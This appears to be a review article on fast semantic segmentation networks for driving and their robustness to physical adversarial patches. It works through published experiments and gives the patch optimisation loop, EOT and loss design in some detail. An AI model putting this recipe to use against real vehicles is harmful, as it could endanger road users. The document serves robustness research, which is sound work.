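# Real-time semantic segmentation models and their robustness to physical attacks in autonomous driving

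## Fast segmentation networks and physical attacks

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, pavement, car, pedestrian or sky. The output is a map of these labels, the same size as the image. Object detection draws a box around each car or person, while segmentation also labels things that are not usually counted as separate objects, such as the road surface, a hedge or a wall. A driving system uses the map to find the edge of the drivable surface and to locate people, vehicles, signs and lane markings in the view. Its planning software then uses this information to plan the car's path.

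A car can use a label map only if it arrives in time. For about a decade, researchers have designed real-time networks, which are fast enough to process each camera frame before the next one arrives, usually at 30 frames a second or more on stated hardware. Objects in the street can mislead these networks, as they can mislead slower ones. The main worry is a printed pattern optimised to mislead the network and placed beside the road. Designers leave things out of networks to make them faster, and whether this also makes them less resistant to such patterns depends a good deal on what is left out.

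### Measuring accuracy

Most of this work trains and tests on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images taken from a car in cities in and around Germany. Its 5,000 finely labelled images, each 1024 by 2048 pixels, are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The labels cover 30 classes, 19 of which count towards the score. The organisers keep the test labels private and score submissions on a server. Attack experiments, which alter the images and measure the effect, therefore use the 500 validation images.

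The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, count the pixels where prediction and truth agree on that class, and divide by the pixels that either of them assigns to it. Then average over the classes. Here is an image of 16 pixels with two classes, road (R) and pedestrian (P):

```
Truth        Prediction
R R R R      R R R R
R P P R      R P R R
R P P R      R P R R
R R R R      R P R R
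```

Prediction and truth agree on two pedestrian pixels. Five pixels are labelled P in at least one of the two grids, so the pedestrian class scores 2/5, or 0.40. For road, the grids agree on 11 of the 14 pixels labelled R in at least one of them, so the score is 11/14, or 0.79. The mIoU is the average of the two scores, 0.59. The share of correct pixels is much higher, at 13/16, or 81%, because most of the pixels are road, while mIoU gives each class equal weight regardless of its size.

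With 19 classes, each class contributes only a nineteenth of the mean IoU (mIoU). If a network with an IoU of 0.80 for pedestrians stops finding them altogether, its mIoU falls by 0.80/19, about 4.2 percentage points, which a reader of a results table could easily overlook.

### The time budget

At 30 frames per second, a segmentation network has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.46 metres in that time.

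PSPNet, an accurate convolutional network from 2017, far exceeds this budget. In *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017) timed it at 1,288 milliseconds for one full-size Cityscapes image on a Titan X, a Maxwell-generation graphics card (GPU). In that time, the car would travel almost 18 metres. PSPNet's best score in their comparison, 81.2%, came from a procedure aimed purely at accuracy, which took 51 seconds per image. The car would travel about 700 metres in that time.

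Segmentation can use only part of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame, because the camera also has to deliver the image, software has to convert it, and the planner has to act on the result. Most published frame rates leave out these other steps. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) is unusual in making this clear. Its timing loop repeatedly passes the same pre-loaded image through the network with the rest of the robot's software switched off, so the paper gives every frame rate as "up to" a given figure. A network that just reaches 30 frames a second in such a test will probably not reach it in a vehicle.

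### Where the time goes

A convolutional network passes the image through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with several values (channels) at every position, and computes a new grid by sliding small windows of weights across the old one. Zhao and colleagues put the number of operations in one layer at roughly

c′ × c × k² × h × w / s²

where h and w are the height and width of the incoming map, c and c′ the channels going in and coming out, k the width of the window, and s the stride, the step by which the window moves. Halve both sides of the image and the cost falls to a quarter. Halve the channels in every layer and it again falls to about a quarter. A stride of 2 in an early layer shrinks the map for every layer after it, which is why fast networks downsample early.

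The ICNet paper first tests three ways to speed up a 50-layer PSPNet. Reducing the feature maps from 1/8 to 1/32 of the image's side length lowered the mIoU from 71.7% to 67.1%, and each frame still took 131 milliseconds. Halving the width of the layers gave an mIoU of 67.9% at 170 milliseconds per frame. Shrinking the input image also saved time, but even at half size, a distant person and a distant traffic light disappeared from the label map.

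Removing the last, deepest layers has a different drawback. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *BiSeNet* that it shrinks the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one pixel's label. If only a small square of grey paint can influence a pixel's label, the network can't tell the side of a bus from a wall. Accurate networks therefore contain a context module, which brings information from distant parts of the image to each pixel.

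Capturing fine detail requires a large feature map, and capturing context requires many layers. Networks like PSPNet are slow because they run many layers on a large map. Since 2018, most fast networks have split the work between branches. One branch keeps a high-resolution map but does little computation at each position, while another quickly shrinks the map and applies many layers to it.

The number of operations a network needs does not determine its speed. In *Deep Dual-resolution Networks for Real-time and Accurate Semantic Segmentation of Road Scenes*, Hong, Pan and colleagues (2021) compare two standard backbones (the main stack of layers under a segmentation network): ResNet-18 needs about six times the operations of MobileNetV2 but runs faster on a GTX 1080 Ti, because GPUs handle MobileNetV2's thin, channel-by-channel convolutions badly. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder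 for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) also reports only a weak relation between operations and frame rate. Lightweight networks are therefore not always fast, and a claim about the robustness of one group may not hold for the other.

### ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PIDNet

ICNet, the network of Zhao and colleagues, processes each image at three sizes. A quarter-size copy goes through a PSPNet, including its pyramid pooling module, which averages the feature map over regions of several sizes and makes the averages available at each position. A half-size copy and the full image go through much lighter layers. Cascade feature fusion then merges the branches two at a time by doubling the size of the coarser map, smoothing it with a convolution and adding the finer one. On the validation set, the smallest image alone gives 59.6% in 18 milliseconds. Adding the half-size image raises the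 score to 66.5% and the time to 25 milliseconds, and adding the full image raises them to 67.7% and 33 milliseconds. The final score is within 0.2 points of the thinned PSPNet, which needed 170 milliseconds. The larger images mostly improve results on small regions such as poles and traffic lights.

BiSeNet V1 has a Spatial Path and a Context Path. The Spatial Path consists of three stride-2 convolutions and outputs a feature map at 1/8 of the image's height and width. The Context Path is a small standard backbone, either Xception39 or ResNet-18, followed by global average pooling. This step averages the last feature map over the whole image and adds the result back at every position. A Feature Fusion Module joins the two paths' outputs, brings them to a common scale and weights each channel. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the Context Path alone reached 66.0%. Adding the Spatial Path and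 the fusion module raised this to 67.4%, and global average pooling raised it to 68.4%. The full network, which also has a module that reweights channels using a global average, reached 71.4%. The last two additions, which both pool over the whole image, account for four of the 5.4 points gained.

*BiSeNet V2* (Yu, Gao et al., 2020) keeps BiSeNet's two-branch design but rebuilds both branches. The Detail Branch is wide and shallow. The Semantic Branch is deep and narrow, with a quarter as many channels as the Detail Branch in its early stages, and ends in global average pooling, as in BiSeNet. Guided aggregation then merges the branches, using the Semantic Branch's output as gates between 0 and 1 that control how much of the Detail Branch's features pass through, at two scales. The Detail Branch alone scores 62.4% and the Semantic Branch alone 64.7%. Adding their outputs gives 68.6%, and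 guided aggregation gives 69.7%. Extra prediction heads, used only during training, contribute a further 3.5 points and add no computation at inference.

DDRNet, by Hong and colleagues, makes both branches deep. The branches split from a shared trunk, and one keeps its feature map at 1/8 of the image's side length while the other shrinks its map to 1/64. Along the way, the network repeatedly downsamples the fine map to merge it into the coarse one and upsamples the coarse map to merge it into the fine one. The coarse branch ends in the Deep Aggregation Pyramid Pooling Module (DAPPM), which pools the map over increasingly large windows, up to the entire image, and adds the result for each window size to the result for the next larger one before a further convolution. For a 1024 by 1024 image, the map entering this module is only 16 by 16, so the module adds very little computation. It raised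 the mIoU from 74.1% to 77.8% and lowered the speed from 107.9 to 101.6 frames per second, adding about 0.6 milliseconds per frame.

In *PIDNet*, Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya (2022) argue that when the branches of a two-branch network merge, broad context tends to overwhelm fine detail, so small objects get absorbed into their larger neighbours. They compare this to a controller that overshoots its target because it reacts only to the present error (P, proportional) and the accumulated error (I, integral). Engineers correct the overshoot by adding a derivative term (D), which reacts to change. A toy calculation illustrates the difference between the branches. In a one-dimensional network with three layers, each with a window three positions wide, there are 27 routes from input to output. With a stride of 1, as in a detail branch, 19 of these routes start at the central position or its two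 neighbours, compared with only 7 with a stride of 2, as in a context branch.

PIDNet has three branches: P for detail, I for context and D for object boundaries. Partway through the network, a module called Pag estimates the probability σ that the P and I features at each pixel belong to the same object, and outputs σ × I + (1 − σ) × P. At the end, a second module, Bag, uses the D branch to weight P more heavily along boundaries and I more heavily elsewhere. The largest version, PIDNet-L, uses DAPPM as its context module, while the small and medium versions, PIDNet-S and PIDNet-M, use a parallel variant called PAPPM. In PIDNet-S, PAPPM matches DAPPM's accuracy and raises the speed from 83.7 to 93.2 frames per second.

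The evidence for the merging scheme is weak. Replacing plain addition with both Pag and Bag raised PIDNet-L's mIoU from 80.7% to 80.9%. Hong and colleagues trained their smallest network four times and found a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so a gain of 0.2 could well be due to chance. Training the network to predict boundaries helped more, adding 1.1 points.

All these designs reduce width and fine-scale computation but keep the context module, because it adds very little computation on a heavily downsampled feature map and improves accuracy by several points. Since the module carries context to distant pixels, it can also spread the effect of an adversarial patch to them.

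### PSPNet and SegFormer

PSPNet, the slow convolutional network, processes the image in a single branch. It keeps its feature map at 1/8 of the image's height and width through its deepest and widest layers, and uses dilated convolution, which spaces out the points each filter samples, to widen the receptive field. For a 1024 by 1024 image, Hong and colleagues list PSPNet at 1,065 billion operations, compared with 141 billion for their large DDRNet-39.

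*SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a transformer, a network whose main operation is self-attention, in which every position computes a weight for other positions and takes in a weighted mixture of their features. It has no separate context module because self-attention gathers context from the first stage on. The computation for self-attention grows with the square of the number of positions. A 1024 by 1024 crop has 65,536 positions in SegFormer's first stage, which would give 4.3 billion pairs. SegFormer reduces the number of positions on one side of the comparison by a factor of 64 in that stage, leaving 67 million pairs, and by factors of 16, 4 and 1 in the later stages. A very small decoder combines the features of all four stages into the label map.

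The family runs from B0, with 3.8 million parameters, to B5, with 84.7 million. All the models share one design, which makes the family useful for separating the effect of size from the effect of architecture. Only B0 comes near real time, and it ran at 15 frames a second on full-size images. Shrinking the image's short side to 512 pixels raised its speed to 47.6 frames a second but lowered mIoU by 4.3 points.

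### Published accuracy and speed

The figures in the table come from each network's own paper, except those for PSPNet, which come from the comparison in the BiSeNet V2 paper. The input column gives the size at which the network actually processes the image. Several of the papers report results "for a 2048 × 1024 input" but shrink the image first.

| Network | mIoU (%) | Set | Frames/s | Hardware | Processed at | Source |
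|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 78.4 | test | 0.78 | Titan X (Maxwell) | 2048×1024 | Yu and colleagues, 2020 |
| ICNet | 69.5 | test | 30.3 | Titan X (Maxwell) | 2048×1024 | Zhao and colleagues |
| BiSeNet V1, Xception39 | 68.4 | test | 105.8 | Titan XP | 1536×768 | Yu and colleagues, 2018 |
| BiSeNet V1, ResNet-18 | 74.7 | test | 65.5 | Titan XP | 1536×768 | Yu and colleagues, 2018 |
| BiSeNet V2 | 72.6 | test | 156 | GTX 1080 Ti, TensorRT | 1024×512 | Yu and colleagues, 2020 |
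| BiSeNet V2-Large | 75.3 | test | 47.3 | GTX 1080 Ti, TensorRT | 1024×512 | Yu and colleagues, 2020 |
| DDRNet-23-slim | 77.4 | test | 101.6 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2048×1024 | Hong and colleagues |
| DDRNet-23 | 79.4 | test | 37.1 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2048×1024 | Hong and colleagues |
| DDRNet-39 | 80.4 | test | 22.0 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2048×1024 | Hong and colleagues |
| PIDNet-S | 78.6 | test | 93.2 | RTX 3090 | 2048×1024 | Xu and colleagues |
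| PIDNet-M | 80.1 | test | 39.8 | RTX 3090 | 2048×1024 | Xu and colleagues |
| PIDNet-L | 80.6 | test | 31.1 | RTX 3090 | 2048×1024 | Xu and colleagues |
| SegFormer-B0 | 76.2 | validation | 15.2 | not stated | short side 1024 | Xie and colleagues |
| SegFormer-B0 | 71.9 | validation | 47.6 | not stated | short side 512 | Xie and colleagues |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | validation | 2.5 | not stated | 1024×1024 crops | Xie and colleagues |

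**Frame rates measured on different hardware are not comparable.** DDRNet-23 ran at 51.4 frames per second when Xu and colleagues timed it on an RTX 3090, compared with the 37.1 its designers measured on an RTX 2080 Ti. DDRNet-39 rose from 22.0 to 30.8, enough to count as real time, with no change to the network. The rates in the BiSeNet V2 rows were measured with TensorRT, software that speeds up a trained network, while those in the DDRNet and PIDNet rows were measured without it. Copying figures from other papers also introduces errors. The DDRNet paper lists BiSeNet V1's rates under a GTX 1080 Ti, but the BiSeNet paper gives the hardware as a Titan XP.

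A simple correction for differences between GPUs does not help much. *BikeScenes* (2025), on segmenting laser scans from a bicycle, divides each published rate by the GPU's peak computing power and calls the result a coarse measure. Moving to the RTX 3090 sped up DDRNet-23 by 39% but DDRNet-23-slim by only 6%, so no single divisor for a GPU can be right for both models.

Much of the newer work targets smaller computers without greatly improving accuracy. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) reports 74.1% on the validation set at 28.9 frames a second on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small low-power board. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the same network reaches 76.8% at 9.4 frames a second. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet with the CGRA4ML Framework* (2025) reports that LMIINet, a hybrid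 of convolutions and a light transformer, reaches 72.0% at 100 frames a second on an RTX 2080 Ti. The older DDRNet-23-slim scores five points higher at the same speed on the same card model. *Golden Cudgel Network for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes training a larger network and then folding it into a smaller, faster one of equal accuracy.

Transformers started out slow but are getting faster. *StaticSegFormer* (2026) prunes SegFormer-B3, raising its speed from 7 to 9 frames a second at similar accuracy. The 2025 in-car decoder paper speeds up its baseline from 1.1–1.4 frames a second to 4.5–16.5, still short of real time. The bicycle-robot team ran the smaller SegFormer-B0 at up to 62 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, for off-road scenes.

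*EGRNet* (Qaseem, Kamal and Aman, 2026) shrinks the network the most, to 0.46 million parameters, and reports 65.3% on the validation set with half-size images. It describes the network as real-time but gives no frame rate. Its comparison also makes the network look better by listing DABNet, an older small network, at 56.2%, while the BiSeNet V2 paper lists DABNet at 70.1% on the test set with full-size images.

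### Physical attacks

Qaseem and colleagues also treat it as settled that lightweight models often give up robustness for speed. Some evidence from non-adversarial image corruption suggests otherwise. Xie and colleagues report the mIoU of several networks on Cityscapes images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, including blur, noise, snow and fog. ICNet contains a slimmed copy of PSPNet, so the two are a natural comparison. Averaged over the 16 corruptions, ICNet retains 43% of its clean mIoU and PSPNet 44%. SegFormer-B5, which is slower than either real-time family above, retains 80%. These results suggest that architecture matters a great deal and speed by itself hardly at all, but the speed comparison rests on one pair of networks, and the corruptions were not designed to fool them.

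In an attack, somebody deliberately changes the network's input. A *digital attack* edits the image's pixels after capture, for instance by adding faint noise across the whole image. This requires access to the car's data. A *physical attack* changes the scene in front of the camera. It requires only a printed pattern and somewhere to put it, but the pattern has to work despite the effects of the printer's inks, the weather and the camera, and from a range of distances and angles.

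The usual tool for a physical attack is an *adversarial patch*, a visible, bounded pattern optimised to make a network err when the pattern is in view. Qaseem and colleagues try nine attacks on their network and single out the patch as the one relevant to the physical world. To make a patch work when seen from a moving car, attackers optimise its average effect over many random positions, scales and lighting changes, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Pasting a patch into a stored photograph is still a digital attack, however the attacker made the patch.

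Any poster lowers accuracy somewhat, because it hides what is behind it and adds something unfamiliar to the scene. Careful experiments therefore include a *random patch* of the same size and in the same place, but with unoptimised content. The *accuracy kept* is the mIoU with the adversarial patch divided by the mIoU with the random one. Suppose a network scores 78% on clean images, 76% with a random patch and 57% with an adversarial one. The accuracy kept is 57/76, or 75%, and only the fall from 76% to 57% is due to the optimisation. The ratio also makes it fairer to compare networks with different clean scores.

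Researchers can paste a patch into Cityscapes images to test its effect, but the photographs are fixed, so they cannot drive past the patch or view it from the side. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, partly fills that gap. Experimenters can put a billboard in a virtual street, photograph it from a virtual car at any distance, and repeat the same view with a different picture on the billboard. The simulator also supplies the correct label for every pixel. Testing the patch with real ink, light and lenses still requires printing it and taking it outdoors.

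Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each change to the patch changes the output. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and a common approach is to optimise the patch on another network and hope that it also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to *transfer*. White-box tests show how severe an attack can be, but transfer may matter more for a poster on a public road, since cars from different makers drive past it and the attacker is unlikely to have the weights for any of them.

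## Digital patches against three fast networks and one slow one

Researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa ran the first broad test of fast segmentation networks against patches. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, with PSPNet as a slow network for comparison. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) attacked the three fast networks again, scored the results differently and tried two patches at once. This section covers their digital attacks, in which they pasted patches into Cityscapes images. These attacks are white-box, and they are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success.

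Nesti and colleagues list their networks in the supplementary material as DDRNet-23-slim, BiSeNet V1 with the Xception39 backbone, ICNet, and PSPNet with a 101-layer backbone. All four came with published weights. Without a patch, their mIoU on the validation images was 0.78 for DDRNet, 0.69 for BiSeNet, 0.78 for ICNet and 0.79 for PSPNet. These papers give mIoU as a fraction, so 0.78 means 78%. Percentages below show how much of its accuracy a network kept.

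ICNet's 0.78 is about ten points above the 67.7% that Zhao, Qi and colleagues reported on the same images, probably because they released two sets of weights, one trained on the training images alone and one on both the training and validation images. *ICNet tensorflow*, a port of those weights to another software library, scored 67.3% on the validation images with the first set and 80.9% with the second. If the Pisa group used the second set, they tested ICNet on images it had trained on. Networks tend to be more confident on such images, so ICNet may look more robust in these experiments than it is, by an unknown amount.

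### Optimising the patch

An attacker who has the weights can train a patch much as a designer trains a network, except that the network stays fixed and the aim is to make its errors worse. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fill the patch with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Take a street image, add noise to the patch, rescale the patch at random and paste it at a random position.
3. Run the network on the patched image and compute the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse.
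4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every value in the patch, how much a small increase would raise the loss.
5. Add up the gradients over many images and placements, and move the patch a step in that direction.
6. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and return to step 2.

As a formula, one pass through the loop is

δ ← clip( δ + ε × Σ ∇L(f(x̃), y) )

where δ is the patch, x̃ the image with the patch in it, f the network, y the correct labels, L the loss and ε the step size. The sum runs over the images and the random changes to the patch. That sum is what makes this EOT. A pattern that works in only one spot adds little to the total, so the loop favours patterns that work in many.

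Nesti and colleagues optimised each patch over 200 passes through 250 training images. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each value, with a learning rate of 0.5. They then pasted the same finished patch into all 500 validation images, so it had to work on streets that were not used to make it.

The random changes were mild. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range, and the scale varied from 80% to 120%. The patch's centre moved from the middle of the image by at most half the patch's width sideways and half its height up or down. For the largest patch, 300 by 600 pixels, that is 300 pixels sideways in an image 2,048 pixels wide. The group kept the range small so that the optimisation would be stable and quick. The patch therefore always sits near the middle of the view, usually in front of the car, whereas a real billboard would mostly appear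 to one side.

A second term in the loss keeps the pattern smooth, because printers and cameras blur fine noise. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The group gave it a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the adversarial term. They also describe a third term that penalises colours a printer cannot reproduce, but set its weight to zero in these experiments.

### Separating correct pixels from wrong ones

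Attacks of this kind usually use cross-entropy as the loss. For one pixel, it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct class has magnitude 1 − p. When the loss is summed over the image, this is a weakness for an attacker, because the largest gradients come from pixels the network already gets wrong.

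Suppose the network labels 80 of the 100 pixels outside the patch correctly, giving the correct class a probability of p = 0.9, and labels the other 20 wrongly, with p = 0.01. The correctly labeled pixels contribute 80 × 0.1 = 8 to the gradient, and the mislabeled ones contribute 20 × 0.99 = 19.8. If all the contributions point in the same direction, about 71% of the gradient comes from pixels that are already mislabeled, where increasing the loss further can't lower the mIoU.

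Nesti and colleagues met this problem in preliminary tests and split the loss in two. Let Υ be the set of pixels outside the patch that the network still labels correctly. Then

- L₁ is the sum of cross-entropy over the pixels in Υ (still correct),
- L₂ is the sum over the remaining pixels outside the patch (already wrong).

Pixels under the patch count in neither sum, which directs the attack at the rest of the image. The patch then moves in the direction

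γ × ∇L₁ / ‖∇L₁‖ + (1 − γ) × ∇L₂ / ‖∇L₂‖

Dividing each gradient by its length prevents either sum from dominating through size alone, and γ sets the balance between them. In the adaptive version, γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. In the example γ is 0.8, so the correct pixels get 80% of the weight instead of 29%. If the attack later leaves only 30 pixels correct, γ falls to 0.3 and most of the weight goes to pushing the wrong pixels further from the right answer, which should help them stay wrong when the patch moves.

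The text of both papers swaps the two sums, describing L₁ as the loss on misclassified pixels, while the formula computes it over the correctly classified ones. The formula must be right, because the stated plan is to increase the number of errors first. γ starts close to 1, so it must weight the pixels that are still correct.

The group compared the losses by making 200 by 400 patches for ICNet. With EOT, the split loss brought mIoU to a stable level after about 25 passes through the images. With ordinary cross-entropy, mIoU was higher and still falling slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours. Every fixed value of γ they tried, from 0.5 to 1, also beat cross-entropy, so most of the gain seems to come from the split itself. They used the adaptive γ for their main results because it worked best overall.

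### One patch at three sizes

The three patch sizes cover 2.1%, 3.8% and 8.6% of the image. The table gives the mIoU that Nesti and colleagues measured. It also gives the accuracy kept, calculated from those values. The columns marked "fixed" are for patches made without EOT.

| Patch | Network | Random | EOT | Kept | Fixed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150×300 | ICNet | 0.70 | 0.58 | 83% | 0.54 | 77% |
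| | BiSeNet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 71% | 0.39 | 62% |
| | DDRNet | 0.73 | 0.65 | 89% | 0.55 | 75% |
| | PSPNet | 0.76 | 0.42 | 55% | 0.33 | 43% |
| 200×400 | ICNet | 0.67 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.45 | 67% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.61 | 0.29 | 48% | 0.21 | 34% |
| | DDRNet | 0.71 | 0.59 | 83% | 0.42 | 59% |
| | PSPNet | 0.73 | 0.23 | 32% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 300×600 | ICNet | 0.60 | 0.38 | 63% | 0.28 | 47% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.54 | 0.19 | 35% | 0.05 | 9% |
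| | DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 69% | 0.09 | 14% |
| | PSPNet | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.00 | 0% |

With EOT, DDRNet keeps the most performance at every patch size, followed by ICNet and then BiSeNet, with PSPNet last by a wide margin. The largest patch reduces PSPNet's mean accuracy (the share of each class's pixels that it labels correctly, averaged over the classes) to 0.06. A network that gave every pixel of every image the same label would score 1/19, or 0.05.

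The patches also reduce the fast networks' accuracy. Compared with a random patch, an adversarial patch covering 8.6% of the image cuts BiSeNet's accuracy by nearly two thirds. Nesti and colleagues found that the patches affected every class in BiSeNet and PSPNet. In the example images from DDRNet and ICNet, the errors stay in smaller areas close to the patch.

### Leaving out the pixels under the patch

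The follow-up by Rossolini and colleagues reports higher scores for nearly the same experiment. With a random 300 by 600 patch, ICNet's mIoU is 0.75 there and 0.60 in the first paper. The scores differ because the follow-up excludes the pixels that the patch covers. A network can't correctly label what the patch hides, and the patch sits near the middle of the image, where distant people, poles and signs tend to appear. These classes are small, but each counts as much as the road in mIoU. ICNet seemed to lose 18 points to a large random patch in the first paper, but about 15 of those came from the hidden pixels.

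The percentage of accuracy retained changes little, because the hidden pixels lower both scores. With the largest patch, it goes from 69% to 70% for DDRNet, 35% to 34% for BiSeNet, and 63% to 57% for ICNet.

Rossolini and colleagues also split the same area between two patches, one in the middle of each half of the image. The two large patches measure 212 by 424 pixels each and together cover about the same area as a single patch of 300 by 600.

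| Total area | Network | One patch: random / adversarial | Kept | Two patches: random / adversarial | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | ICNet | 0.76 / 0.62 | 82% | 0.74 / 0.49 | 66% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.67 / 0.48 | 72% | 0.64 / 0.50 | 78% |
| | DDRNet | 0.77 / 0.70 | 91% | 0.75 / 0.60 | 80% |
| 3.8% | ICNet | 0.75 / 0.55 | 73% | 0.72 / 0.38 | 53% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.67 / 0.32 | 48% | 0.63 / 0.45 | 71% |
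| | DDRNet | 0.77 / 0.63 | 82% | 0.73 / 0.55 | 75% |
| 8.6% | ICNet | 0.75 / 0.43 | 57% | 0.68 / 0.21 | 31% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.65 / 0.22 | 34% | 0.60 / 0.20 | 33% |
| | DDRNet | 0.76 / 0.53 | 70% | 0.72 / 0.35 | 49% |

Two patches do more harm than one to ICNet and DDRNet at every size. If a patch mostly disrupts predictions in the area around it, two patches some distance apart can disrupt a larger area. At the two smaller sizes, however, two patches harm BiSeNet less than one does. Rossolini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the size of each patch affects BiSeNet more than the number of patches does.

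Using two patches instead of one, with the same total area, also reverses the ranking of ICNet and BiSeNet. ICNet is clearly more robust against one patch but less robust against two at all three sizes, though only slightly at the largest.

### Patches that stay in one place

For the columns marked "fixed" in the first table, Nesti and colleagues dropped the random changes and pasted the patch in the exact centre of every image. These patches are easier to optimise and stronger against every network. They are poor models of a real attack because they lose their strength under simple changes of position or appearance, but they do give an idea of how badly a network can fail. DDRNet loses its lead in this test, falling from 0.65 to 0.09 under the largest fixed patch, while ICNet falls only to 0.28.

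A pattern that ruins DDRNet's segmentation does exist, at least for one position. With EOT, the optimiser did not find a pattern nearly as harmful over a range of positions. There may be no such pattern, in which case DDRNet has some real protection against a patch seen from a moving car, or the search may have been too weak to find one. The results for fixed patches don't show which explanation is right.

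Nesti and colleagues call ICNet the most robust network on Cityscapes, and they chose it for their comparison of losses for that reason. ICNet was the most robust against fixed patches at all three sizes, but DDRNet was the most robust against EOT patches at every size.

### Patches made for another network

In a transfer test in the supplementary material, Nesti and colleagues tested the EOT patch made for each network on the other three. The results bear on whether the search was too weak. The scores match those for the 200 by 400 patches, so the bottom row repeats the random scores for that size.

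| Patch made for | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| BiSeNet | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| PSPNet | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Patches work much better against BiSeNet and PSPNet when they are optimised with the target network's own weights. BiSeNet's own patch lowers its score by 32 points, while patches made for the other networks lower it by at most seven. DDRNet's own patch lowers its score by 12 points, but patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet, without any knowledge of DDRNet, each lower it by nine. An attack that uses the weights should do much better than one that doesn't, so the narrow gap suggests that the optimiser gained little from DDRNet's weights.

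PSPNet's weakness also disappears when the attacker doesn't have its weights. It keeps 92% to 95% of its accuracy against patches made for other networks, and the fast networks keep 87% to 97%. The patch made for PSPNet has little effect on ICNet, even though ICNet contains a slimmed-down PSPNet.

### Patches drawn by a generator

*SEGGUARD* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024), from the University of Surrey, attacks the same three fast networks using a generator, a small network that turns 100 random numbers into a patch. The group needed many patches quickly to train a defence, and optimising a single patch pixel by pixel can take more than an hour. Their attack, A-UGen, uses the split loss from Pisa with the adaptive γ, but the gradient updates the generator's weights instead of the patch's pixels. They used all 2,975 training images, placed the patch anywhere in the picture, and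 excluded the pixels under it from the score.

Gittings and colleagues also made ordinary patches with the Pisa method, which amounts to an independent replication. For the largest patch, optimised and tested near the centre, their supplementary material gives 0.54 for DDRNet, 0.27 for BiSeNet and 0.42 for ICNet. The corresponding figures in the Pisa follow-up were 0.53, 0.22 and 0.43.

When they moved the same patches around the whole image, DDRNet and BiSeNet scored about the same as before, but ICNet dropped from 0.42 to 0.30. Gittings and colleagues criticise the near-central placement as unrealistic, and it also made ICNet look more robust than it was.

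Their main comparison uses patches of 300 by 600 pixels:

| Network | Random noise | Pixel by pixel | Kept | Generator (A-UGen) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 0.76 | 0.53 | 70% | 0.26 | 34% |
| BiSeNet | 0.65 | 0.42 | 65% | 0.16 | 25% |
| ICNet | 0.73 | 0.30 | 41% | 0.49 | 67% |

The generator lowers DDRNet's score by 50 points, BiSeNet's by 49 and ICNet's by 24. DDRNet is the most robust of the three under one attack but keeps half as much as ICNet under the other.

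Some of these figures are uncertain. The 0.42 for BiSeNet understates the strength of the pixel-by-pixel attack, since the supplementary material reports a patch that lowers it to 0.25. A separate table on defences in the main paper lists 0.45 for ICNet under the pixel-by-pixel patch and 0.36 for DDRNet under the generator. The reversal between DDRNet and ICNet also holds with those numbers.

The generator's advantage against DDRNet may have little to do with the use of a generator. Gittings and colleagues also optimised patches pixel by pixel at lower resolutions and enlarged them before pasting. A patch of 128 by 256 pixels lowered the mIoU to 0.21, while the finest patch lowered it only to 0.54. They don't name the network in the table, but of the three only DDRNet scores about 0.54 under the ordinary attack. If it is DDRNet, the Pisa method can also greatly reduce its mIoU by optimising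 fewer, coarser pixels. A patch of 128 by 256 has less than a fifth as many values to optimise as one of 300 by 600, and fine detail is easily lost in rescaling.

This mostly answers the question that the fixed patches left open. Some patterns do ruin DDRNet over many positions, but the first search didn't find them, so the 69% that DDRNet kept largely reflects how well that search worked.

### Are fast networks sturdier?

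In the EOT columns of the first table, all three fast networks resist patches better than PSPNet at all three sizes, so fast networks may be more robust than slow ones. Rossolini and colleagues suggest this is because real-time networks usually lack the rich sequence of context modules that could make larger networks easy to attack. But the three fast networks also have context modules, and ICNet uses the same pyramid pooling as PSPNet.

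The comparison also includes only one slow network, PSPNet, which differs from the others in depth, width and the resolution at which it does most of its computation. Any of these differences could matter more than its speed. ICNet comes closest to a controlled comparison, but its two extra branches and its probable training on the test images confound the result. Nobody repeated the comparison, as the follow-up and the Surrey group both left PSPNet out. These experiments therefore never tested PSPNet against two patches, a generator or a coarse patch.

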